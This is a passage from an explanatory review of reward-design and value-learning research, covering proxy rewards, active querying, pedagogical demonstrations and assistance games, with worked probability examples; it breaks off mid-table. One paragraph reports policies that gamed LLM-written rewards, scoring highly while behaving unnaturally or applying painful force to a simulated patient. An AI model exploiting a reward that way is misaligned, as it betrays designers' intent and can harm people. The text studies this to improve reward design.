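Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a familiar frustration of tuning: a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. They let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment and leave the robot to infer the true reward behind them all:

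P(true | proxy 1, ..., proxy N) ∝ P(true) × P(proxy 1 | true, environment 1) × ... × P(proxy N | true, environment N)

Each factor is the one that inverse reward design uses for a single proxy, with its own normaliser. Multiplying the factors assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward. If you already knew the true reward, seeing the proxy Alice wrote for one environment would not help you predict the one she wrote for another.

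Suppose the robot gets a reward of -1 for every step. In a meadow, it can take 3 steps across 2 grass cells or 5 steps on dirt. In a park, the grass route is the same but the dirt route takes 9 steps. Alice wants the robot to take the dirt route in the meadow and the grass route in the park. A single reward function produces both choices only if its weight for each grass cell is between -3 and -1. If she writes a separate reward function for each place, any weight below -1 works in the meadow and any weight above -3 works in the park, so she might choose -5 for the meadow and 0 for the park.

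The robot assumes the true weight for grass is 0, -2 or -5, and at first treats each as equally likely. As in the earlier grass example, beta is 1 and each route corresponds to one proxy.

| True grass weight | Chance of a proxy that goes round the meadow | Chance of a proxy that crosses the park | Product | Robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| -2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
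| -5 | 0.9997 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Alice never typed -2, but the robot now gives it a probability of 0.85. Ratner and colleagues' robot plans with the average of the possible rewards and does not use risk-averse planning. The average here is about -1.8, which produces the right route in both places.

Two studies tested the method in 2018 on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights for a robot crossing five grid maps. Each did this once with a separate reward for each map and once with a single reward for all five. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for the movement of a simulated robot arm, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

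Regret is the true reward the robot loses by planning with the reward it has instead of the true one. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in environments the participants had not seen. Ratings of ease rose by 84.6 percent. In the grid study, the average rating went from 2.35 to 5.49.

Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. This reduced regret, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

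The participants' job was easier in one way than a real designer's, because they didn't have to decide what the robot should do. The researchers showed them the trajectory that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it.

Three further grid studies, with 80 participants each, tested when the method helps. On average it took 25.7 percent less time and produced 43.6 percent less regret, a smaller advantage than before. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, participants had to consider every weight on every map, and with only two, the trade-off was trivial with or without the method. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. A self-driving car may have millions of miles of recorded driving, so its designers would need a way to choose which situations need their own reward function.

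### Choosing what to ask

Another approach is to keep one training environment and ask the designer more about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposed this, using the example of a program that buys Alice's flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on offer, a 7-dollar nonstop, and considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

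Her finished reward shows only which flight she likes best. The program can learn more by asking her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. With one, it would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and with the other, an 8-dollar daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice shows whether she would pay 2 dollars more to avoid flying overnight.

The program scores each possible question by how much it expects to learn from the answer:

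expected information = H(answer) - average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The average is over the true rewards the program has not ruled out.

Suppose beta is 1 and, under the program's prior, Alice is equally likely to be willing to pay 3 dollars or nothing to avoid an overnight flight. She would choose the daytime flight with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The average is 0.43, so H(answer) is 0.98 bits. Given her true reward, the answer would still have an average entropy of 0.68 bits, because she sometimes chooses the worse option. The question is therefore expected to provide 0.30 bits of information about her reward. If she chooses the daytime flight, the probability that she minds overnight flights rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

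The subtraction stops the program from asking questions whose answers are hard to predict but uninformative. If the program would buy the same flight under either of two reward functions, Alice has no reason to prefer one over the other, and H(answer) is 1 bit. But it would also be 1 bit if the program knew exactly what she wanted, so the expected information gain from the question is 0 bits.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question. In a discrete query, Alice chooses from a small set of complete reward functions, and can look at the behaviour each would produce before choosing. In a feature query, most of the weights are fixed and she sets the remaining one, two or three, perhaps with sliders. Choices from small sets can reveal more than letting her pick freely from all the rewards. If there are five rewards in all, learning her favourite distinguishes five possibilities, but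 enough comparisons between pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is hers. Small sets also reduce the computation needed for inference, because the normaliser only has to cover the rewards in the question.

The researchers tested this with simulated designers in two settings: a set of 100 flights described by 20 features, and a grid where the robot had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. They allowed 20 questions and measured regret in 100 new environments. Letting the designer choose any reward taught the robot more in the first round, but in the experiment on question size, offering small sets led to lower regret after as few as five questions. Well-chosen questions also worked better than random ones, and the difference grew as random questions became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty.

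The robot could also learn a true reward that depended on combinations of features, even though every question used simple weighted sums. But if it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum too, it became confident and still performed badly. Asking more questions does not fix this, because the true reward is not among those the robot considers.

No real person answered these questions, so the results leave out how tiring or confusing people might find them. The simulation also assumed that the designer knows her own true reward, but in practice she may be working for someone else. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment closer to this, in which 11 practitioners had to choose reward functions to suit a domain expert, using a ranking of 12 trajectories. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method for people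 who are not experts in reward design. It helps them turn their objectives into measurable terms, then fits the weights by asking which behaviours they prefer. The method keeps only weights that fit every answer, and has a bound on how many questions it needs to narrow them to a chosen precision.

The robot can't learn anything about lava from questions about rewards if its one training environment has no lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing new environments as well.

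### Environments that expose a flaw

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) developed that idea. The robot takes the designer's current proxy reward, infers what the true reward might be, and searches a large collection of environments for the one where a new reward from her would be most informative. She revises her reward to work in that environment, or writes a separate one for it, and the process repeats. The robot again scores each environment by expected information. To keep the calculation manageable, it looks only one question ahead and assumes that she will respond with the true reward.

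They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six terms, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. They compared the environments the robot chose with random ones and with the most difficult ones, measured by how close vehicles and cones were to the car. With simulated designers, the robot's choices led to significantly lower regret than either alternative. Crowded roads were often less useful because earlier versions of the reward already worked well on them, while a fairly empty road with two other vehicles could make the car crash.

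The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They had no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The rewards designed with the robot's environments caused the fewest on average. Some of the environments the experts rated as the worst failures involved no violation, such as one in which a car narrowly missed another. An automatic search for crashes would not have found these, which is a good reason to let uncertainty about the reward guide the search.

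However, the robot can only propose environments from its collection, so if none of them contains lava, it will not ask about lava. He and Dragan assume that the robot has a realistic collection of environments and either a simulator or a known model of how the world works. The robot must also solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment, which limits how many it can consider.

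Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design. In the usual loop, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model writes several reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the system keeps the best reward function and has the model revise it. The paper compares six such methods and tests 30 separate design choices, of which only four clearly helped.

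Two of them also watched the resulting behaviour. In simulated tasks that required a humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the reward supplied with the task, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small, but it suggests that searching faster for a high-scoring reward does not remove the need to find out what the designer meant. The loop selects rewards by their results and does not infer a distribution over true rewards, which He and Dragan use to find flaws.

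### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

People also reveal what they want by reacting to a robot, and they may do this when they have no intention of designing a reward. Jeon and colleagues, whose 2020 framework also covers proxy rewards, fit many such reactions into one formula:

P(choice | true reward) = exp(beta × value of choice) / sum of exp(beta × value of option) over the choice set

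An option's value is the true reward of the robot behaviour it stands for, or the average true reward if it could stand for several behaviours. The set of options and how they translate into behaviour depend on the kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
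| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

Comparisons are the simplest case, and work just like Ana's choice between the lawn and the gravel path.

The formula can also handle a reaction that does not look like a choice between trajectories, such as switching the robot off. Suppose the robot is about to cross an unfamiliar cell that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 0 or -6. Reaching the target is worth 4, so carrying on is worth 4 if the cell is harmless and -2 if it is harmful, while stopping is worth 0. With beta at 1, Alice switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if the cell is harmful and 0.02 if it is harmless. If she switches it off, the robot's belief that the cell is harmful rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

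If she leaves it running, the belief falls to 0.11, provided that she was watching and could have reached the switch. Her inaction gives the robot evidence about the unfamiliar cell itself, which her original proxy could not provide.

A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as Ratner and colleagues do with proxies. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They begin with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A proxy that works in two training environments rules out many of them, but some that remain would bring the arm too close to the person in new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining weights produce the right behaviour in both training environments and two test environments. Jeon and colleagues chose the feedback themselves,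 so the example shows that these kinds of feedback can be combined but doesn't show how much an ordinary user would need to give.

They also had a robot choose which kind of feedback to request in simulated grid worlds. It did best by asking for demonstrations early, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to work out the details. Researchers on two earlier projects had chosen the same order by hand.

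### What the choice of feedback reveals

When someone has several ways to respond, the one she uses is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice. They treat it as two noisily rational choices, first of a kind of feedback and then of a particular response within that kind:

P(kind | true reward) ∝ exp(beta0 × expected value of the behaviour that kind would lead to)

Beta0 measures how reliably the person picks the most suitable kind of feedback. The probability of her response is the probability that she picks the kind of feedback it belongs to, multiplied by the probability that she then gives that response.

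In one example, a robot is heading for a goal by a route that crosses lava, and a person can either switch it off or correct its path so that it goes safely around. Every correction still ends at the goal, so a robot that compares her correction only with other corrections learns nothing about how much the goal matters. But she could also have switched the robot off, so her choice to correct it is evidence that she wants it to reach the goal.

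For example, suppose the robot already knows that lava is very bad and thinks the goal is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. The detour reduces the reward by 2, so correcting the robot is worth 2 if the goal matters and -2 if it does not, while switching it off is worth 0. If beta0 is 1 and she carries out her chosen response without error, she corrects the robot with probability 0.88 if the goal matters and 0.12 if it does not. Her correction therefore raises the robot's belief that the goal matters from 0.5 to 0.88.

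On another map, every correction still leads through lava, so the best response is to switch the robot off. After being switched off, a robot that accounts for the corrections the person could have made becomes more certain that lava is bad than one that considers only the off switch. In simulations of both situations, accounting for the person's choice of feedback reduced regret in new environments, and it helped more when the simulated person chose more reliably.

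The method can give wrong results if people choose a kind of feedback for other reasons. Someone may press the off button because it is closer, or because pushing a heavy robot is hard work. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed she had picked it carefully drew badly distorted conclusions and had high regret. The robot did much better when she was moderately reliable, even if it had the exact value of beta0 wrong. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the choice of feedback when there are signs that a person chooses poorly.

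### When separate pieces of evidence share a mistake

Multiplying probabilities works well when the errors in different pieces of evidence are independent and the model of the person is about right. If the model is wrong, two sources can contradict each other. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake.

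Suppose a robot starts out thinking a woman is equally likely to want toast, cake or neither. Based on her words alone, it would give toast a probability of 0.899, cake 0.001 and neither 0.1. Based on her habits alone, it would give the same figures with toast and cake reversed. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and normalizing gives a probability of about 0.85 that she wants neither, although that was unlikely based on either source alone. The robot would do better to remain unsure whether she wants toast or cake.

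Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that does roughly this. It starts from two reward functions, one from each source, and simulates sets of trajectories, some following one reward and the rest following the other. It varies the mixture between sets and infers a reward that would explain each set. They prove that, judged by the true reward, following any of the resulting rewards does at least as well as following the worse of the original two. In a simulated kitchen where dough can become either cake or toast, a robot with conflicting rewards should make the dough and then wait to learn more. Their method was among the best at keeping both options open, though it sometimes did nothing.

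When its two sources contradict each other, the robot can detect that something is wrong. If both make the same mistake, there is no such warning, and the method will adopt whatever behaviour they agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recognise that the more a robot learns from agreement between its sources, the less protection it has when both are wrong.

Designers repeat themselves across environments. A person who writes rewards for five environments may start each one from the weights she used in the last. Designers who score each situation on its own merits, as Booth and colleagues observed, would probably do the same in the next environment.

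Suppose Alice writes rewards for five meadows like the one above, and all five send the robot round the grass. If the robot compares only grass weights of 0 and -2 and treats the rewards as independent, its belief that she minds about grass rises to 0.99995. Now suppose that one designer in ten makes an error that sends the robot round the grass every time, whatever she wants. If the robot allows for this, its belief reaches 0.81 after the first meadow and 0.88 after the second, but falls back to 0.85 after the fifth. It falls because a designer who makes only random errors has nearly an even chance of slipping at least once in five attempts, so five consistent rewards are evidence of the repeated error.

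The revision process in He and Dragan has a related weakness. When the designer keeps one reward that has to work in every environment so far, the robot treats each revision as a new, independent observation about all those environments. The robot therefore counts the first environment again in every round, even if the designer has barely changed the weights that matter there.

Writing rewards for more environments of the same kind takes more of the designer's time without correcting a mistake that all her rewards share. A different kind of feedback is more likely to correct it because, as Mindermann and colleagues point out, people are much better at judging behaviour than at writing rewards. The participant whose reward made a hungry agent drink for ever would probably have rejected that behaviour at once if asked to compare it with eating. She could also have shown the agent what to do,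 without writing any numbers.

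## Demonstrations given to teach a goal

What an observer should infer from a demonstration depends on whether the demonstrator was trying to teach. Suppose Ana can cross a park equally quickly by the lawn or a paved path, and she knows that visitors may walk on the grass. She might take either route if she is only on her way to the gate, but she will walk on the grass if she wants to show a newcomer that it is allowed.

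Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person being observed is only doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models what changes when that person is also showing the task to somebody, and tests the model on people. In its opening example, a cook teaching a complete beginner to prepare chicken makes sure he sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat.

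### From doing to showing

The model has three layers, much like the Rational Speech Acts model.

Doing: P(actions | reward) ∝ exp(beta × value of the actions)

Observing: P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, doing) × P(reward)

Showing: P(actions | reward) ∝ P(reward | actions, observing)^alpha

The first two layers are ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the noisily rational rule applied at each step. In the third, a person demonstrating the task imagines an observer who reasons this way. The demonstrator favours the actions that would make the observer most confident in the true reward. Alpha measures how reliably she does this, as it does for a speaker. When alpha is 1, the probability that she picks a sequence of actions is proportional to the confidence in the true reward it would give the observer.

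Suppose someone in the park loses 2 points for walking on the grass if it is forbidden and none if it is allowed. Beta is 1, and the newcomer initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

| | Lawn | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's choice if she is only walking and grass is allowed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ana's choice if she is only walking and grass is forbidden | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Newcomer's belief that grass is allowed, after seeing her choice | 0.81 | 0.36 |
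| Ana's choice if she is showing that grass is allowed, alpha 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Ana's choice if she is showing that grass is allowed, alpha 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If Ana takes the path, she misleads the newcomer a little, because people who have to keep off the grass take the path more often than people who don't.

Ho and colleagues adapted the showing formula from earlier models of teaching by example. If you want to teach someone what an even number is, the examples (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202) are both correct, and drawing even numbers at random with replacement is equally likely to produce either set. But a learner who saw the first set would probably conclude that you meant the number 2.

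Actions, unlike words, have no conventional meanings for an observer to start from. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) argue that an observer starts instead from the goals that would ordinarily lead someone to act that way. Teacher and learner could also reason about each other indefinitely. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes models of teaching whose solution is a fixed point, where the teacher's choices and the learner's interpretations agree. The 2016 model stops this reasoning earlier, with a teacher who addresses an observer who doesn't know she is teaching.

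### Signalling which goal is meant

Reaching a goal reveals where it is, but some routes reveal it more clearly than others. In a grid three squares wide and two high, with the start in the middle of the bottom row and a goal in each top corner, a walker can reach the left goal by going up and then left, or left and then up. Suppose walkers make a wrong move one time in ten and otherwise choose equally among the good moves. A walker heading for the right goal would have to make one mistake to reach the left goal by going up first, but two to reach it by going left first. An observer would therefore be 90 percent sure of the left goal after seeing the first route and 98 percent sure after the second. Ho and colleagues prove that a person showing the goal will prefer the clearer route in a two-goal grid of this kind.

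A 2016 experiment tested the prediction on 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 59 of whom were included in the analysis. It used a larger grid with three possible goals, and everyone was told where the reward was. One group was paid for reaching the reward, and the other according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people demonstrating for a partner would more often enter from a particular side. They did so on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

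For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were demonstrating the goal swerved more often than people who were not (on 0.83 trials against 0.26). The researchers suggest that swerving may signal an intention to head straight for the goal, presumably because a zigzag is the closest path to a diagonal on a grid. They noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had predicted.

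### Teaching which colours are safe

If a learner only has to repeat a task in the same place, the teacher can simply do it and let him copy her. Demonstrating the task in a way meant to teach its goal becomes more useful when he has to apply the lesson somewhere else. Speakers in Sumers and colleagues' mushroom simulations also began to describe features in that situation.

For their second 2016 experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited another 60 people and analysed results from 58, with 29 in each group. Participants moved across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (-2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions, and everyone played one test round with each.

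The researchers told both groups which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
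| Number of returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it went through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. All three differences in the table were statistically significant. The showing model also fitted the showing group better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when that model allowed for very random behaviour, so these people were not just being careless.

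The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they won. But the game did not deduct points for extra steps, so a detour over safe tiles took longer without lowering the score.

Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that every demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm estimated the true reward more accurately when demonstrators, human or simulated, were showing the task than when they were only doing it. The paper charts the distances between learned and true reward weights but does not state an average gain.

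The researchers had also stopped the algorithm from giving any colour a positive weight. This probably helped, because a literal observer who sees someone loop over orange tiles could easily conclude that she likes them. In the park example, suppose the newcomer also considers a third possibility, that walking on grass is worth +2 to Ana, and initially thinks all three are equally likely. If he sees her cross the lawn twice and assumes she is not teaching, he thinks there is a 0.75 probability that she enjoys walking on grass and only a 0.24 probability that it is merely allowed.

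### Weighing the lesson against the task

The 2016 showing formula has no separate term for the demonstrator's own reward, so it cannot represent how much she would sacrifice to make a point. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, addressed this by adding the two motives together at every step:

showing reward = task reward + kappa × (observer's new belief in the true reward − his old belief)

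Kappa measures how much the demonstrator cares about informing the observer. She plans her whole route using this combined reward, predicting how each move will change her position and the observer's beliefs.

Suppose the grass is wet and Ana loses 1 point by walking on it, which the newcomer does not know. His belief in the true rule ends up 0.45 higher if she crosses the lawn than if she takes the path. With kappa at 1, the lesson is worth about 0.45 points, less than the point she would lose, so she should take the path. With kappa at 10, it is worth about 4.5 points, so she should cross the lawn. A second crossing raises his belief from 0.81 to 0.95, and a third raises it only to 0.99. The revised model can therefore explain both why people loop and why they stop.

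When the researchers fitted this model to the 2016 tile data, including the observer's beliefs significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

Robot designers face the same trade-off in reverse when they want a robot's behaviour to reveal its goal, a property they call legibility. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that designers can keep making a robot more legible by accepting less efficient plans, and that they nearly always have to balance legibility against efficiency.

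Ho and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants lost points by behaving informatively. The 80 participants had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next square. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time, and weak ones a quarter of the time. The 41 people in the showing group had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner got it right.

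The showing group jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. An observer who learns only from outcomes gets as much information from a safe jump as from a risky one. But someone who tries to jump a red tile expects to lose 2.5 points if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so the attempt suggests that she believes they are strong, even if she lands on the red tile. A demonstrator has reason to take that risk only if she expects the observer to think about her intentions. In simulations, demonstrators made more risky jumps for an observer who did this, but not for one who only tracked causes and effects.

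The model distinguished the groups less clearly here. It fitted even the doing group significantly better than ordinary planning did, though the improvement was much larger in the showing group.

More recent studies of people have examined movement and gesture rather than the teaching of rewards. *Praxis, demonstration and pantomime* (2024) used motion capture to compare ordinary actions with demonstrations, and found that people slow down and exaggerate their movements when someone is supposed to learn from them. *Showing how* (Campisi, Slonimska and Özyürek, 2026) compared how 16 Italian and 16 Dutch adults demonstrated things to children and to other adults. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Italians and Dutch share the same gestural instinct for teaching*, neither group made more gestures overall for children, but both used more two-handed gestures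 that depicted what they were explaining.

### What observers learn from being shown

If the newcomer is a pragmatic observer, he assumes that Ana is teaching, here with alpha at 5. Seeing her on the lawn then raises his belief that grass is allowed to 0.997 instead of 0.81, and seeing her on the path lowers it to 0.02 instead of 0.36. But if grass is allowed and Ana is only walking to the gate, she takes the path half the time, and he then becomes almost certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

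In 2018, Ho and colleagues tested how much this assumption helps human observers. They used 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment, half from people doing the task and half from people showing it. New participants each watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

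Observers' odds of answering correctly were 1.5 times as high when the demonstration was made to teach, whatever they had been told. Telling them that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied the odds by only 1.14. Someone who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time would be right about 78 percent of the time with a demonstration made to teach, and about 73 percent of the time if told that the demonstrator was teaching. Each change raised confidence by between 3 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, so telling people that they were being taught increased their confidence more than their accuracy warranted.

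In the jumper experiment, 320 observers judged whether the tiles were strong or weak. Demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about the demonstrator's intent had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that this information could add little because observers had only two possibilities to distinguish, not eight, and the demonstrations already differed so much.

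The demonstrator's apparent intent mattered more in an experiment with children that Butler and Markman published in 2012. While tidying up, an experimenter let a magnetic block touch some paperclips, which stuck to it. She either seemed to drop the block by accident, placed it there deliberately without addressing the child, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it there. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the experimenter had addressed them, and their effort did not differ detectably between the other two demonstrations. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

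Ho and colleagues' model reproduces the four-year-olds' behaviour. Placing the block on the paperclips does not help with tidying, so a literal observer treats it as noise, but a pragmatic observer can explain it as an attempt to teach. These results were already known, so reproducing them supports the model less strongly than predicting them would have.

### Showing compared with telling

A teacher can often explain the rule instead of demonstrating it. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two methods in a game where a learner had eight seconds to move a robot around and collect objects. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner text messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

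All the teachers could see each object's value, but some could not see its shape or colour. The researchers also tested people playing alone, with the values visible and with them hidden.

| | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Playing alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher does not see shapes and colours | 105 |
| Messages, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
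| Messages, teacher does not see shapes and colours | 59 |
| Playing alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

Across 164 pairs, explanation and demonstration worked about equally well when both people could see the shapes and colours. When the teacher could not see them, explanation did no better than having no teacher. These teachers gave messages such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help the learner in the next round because the objects were in different places. A demonstrator could collect the valuable objects without knowing what they looked like to the learner, who could then work out what they had in common.

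Demonstrations still work under some differences in perception, but not all. The learner in this experiment always saw the features that mattered. A robot whose sensors could not tell circles from squares would not be able to learn the rule, however well somebody played.

Explanation conveyed details better when the teacher could see the features. Only learners in that condition gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. Learners who watched demonstrations learned the general value of circles better but missed the finer differences, because a teacher who collects a pink circle does not show whether she wanted it for its colour, its shape or both.

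Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up also called *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. Across 208 pairs, messages conveyed rules more accurately than demonstrations did, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, if the teacher had collected mostly triangles, the learner might decide that all triangles were good and nothing else was. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers again hid the features from some teachers, which greatly impaired explanation but not demonstration.

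That second experiment also limits what one can conclude from the tile study. Of the 1,430 demonstrations, 1,078 (75 percent) achieved the highest possible score for the round. The 2020 demonstrators had also mostly tried to score points, although their own scores did not count and they could have collected a bad object to teach something. One possible reason is that good play in this game already shows which objects are valuable, so a teacher has less reason to depart from it. In the tile game, by contrast, an efficient route could leave an observer not knowing whether some colours were safe.

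The experiments show that people adapt their demonstrations for an observer, at least when their ordinary behaviour would be ambiguous. Other researchers later reused the tile-colour data to test whether a robot learns more by assuming that people do this.

### Artificial teachers and learners

When the teacher and the learner are both artificial, researchers can decide how each behaves. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) did this with two simulated robot arms that arranged three coloured blocks into any of 35 configurations. One demonstration could often fit several goals. For example, if the red and green blocks are close together and the blue one is farther away, moving blue next to red might mean that the goal is to have those two together, or to have all three together.

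An ordinary teacher learned only to reach the goals. A pedagogic teacher also used Bayes' rule during training to infer the most likely goal from its own movements, and earned extra reward if that was the goal it had been pursuing. When two goals could be confused, 64 percent of the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9 percent of the pedagogic teacher's.

The learner inferred the goal of each demonstration by working out which goal would have made it act that way itself, and the teacher told it whether it was right. The researchers called a learner pragmatic if it earned extra reward for making its own goals recognisable in the same way. Unlike the pragmatic observer in Ho and colleagues' model, this learner did not assume that the teacher had chosen its actions to be informative.

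The researchers multiplied the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its success at reaching them to get an overall score.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Overall score, 100 per goal | Overall score, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 31% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 61% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
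| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Both changes helped most when demonstrations were scarce, and in that case changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. None of the combinations mastered all 35 goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, or 3,500 in total. The people in the tile experiment judged the colours after a single demonstration, but they had only eight reward functions to consider and already knew how people behave.

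Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent had a model of the other. The teacher favoured demonstrations that it could itself interpret, and the learner interpreted them as if it had produced them. The method therefore probably depends on the two acting similarly, which a person teaching a robot cannot assume.

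## Human and robot partners who interpret each other's actions

In the teaching experiments, one person gave a demonstration and someone else applied the lesson later, but a person working alongside a robot often gives no separate lesson. She might start chopping tomatoes for soup, and the robot has to help while it is still working out what she is making. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a cooperative game between two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

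### One reward that only the human knows

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. Each has a separate set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. Its other parts are

- a set of possible goals,
- a reward function that scores the state and both actions under each goal,
- a probability distribution over the starting state and the goal, which both players know, and
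- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen goal that only the human sees. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same true reward, so the robot has no separate objective that could conflict with the human's.

A robot in an assistance game shares the human's reward instead of copying it. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot's aim is for her to have coffee. A robot that used inverse reinforcement learning to infer her reward function, then adopted it as its own, would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish their model from a 2014 model by Fern and others, in which the helper did not know the goal either. That model treated the human as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach the helper anything.

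In an assistance game, the human has a reason to inform the robot, because they share a reward and a robot that understands the goal will earn more of it. Ho and colleagues' model of demonstrations needed an extra term, weighted by kappa, for how much the demonstrator cared about informing her observer, but an assistance game does not. The human should inform the robot whenever its improved help would gain more reward than she loses by signaling. Because the reward is shared, the robot should also study what she does.

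In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth theta to the human and a staple is worth 1 − theta. The robot initially considers every value of theta from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if theta were exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees one of each, it will make 50 of each. If it sees two staples, it concludes that theta is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Now suppose theta is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly.

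| Human makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

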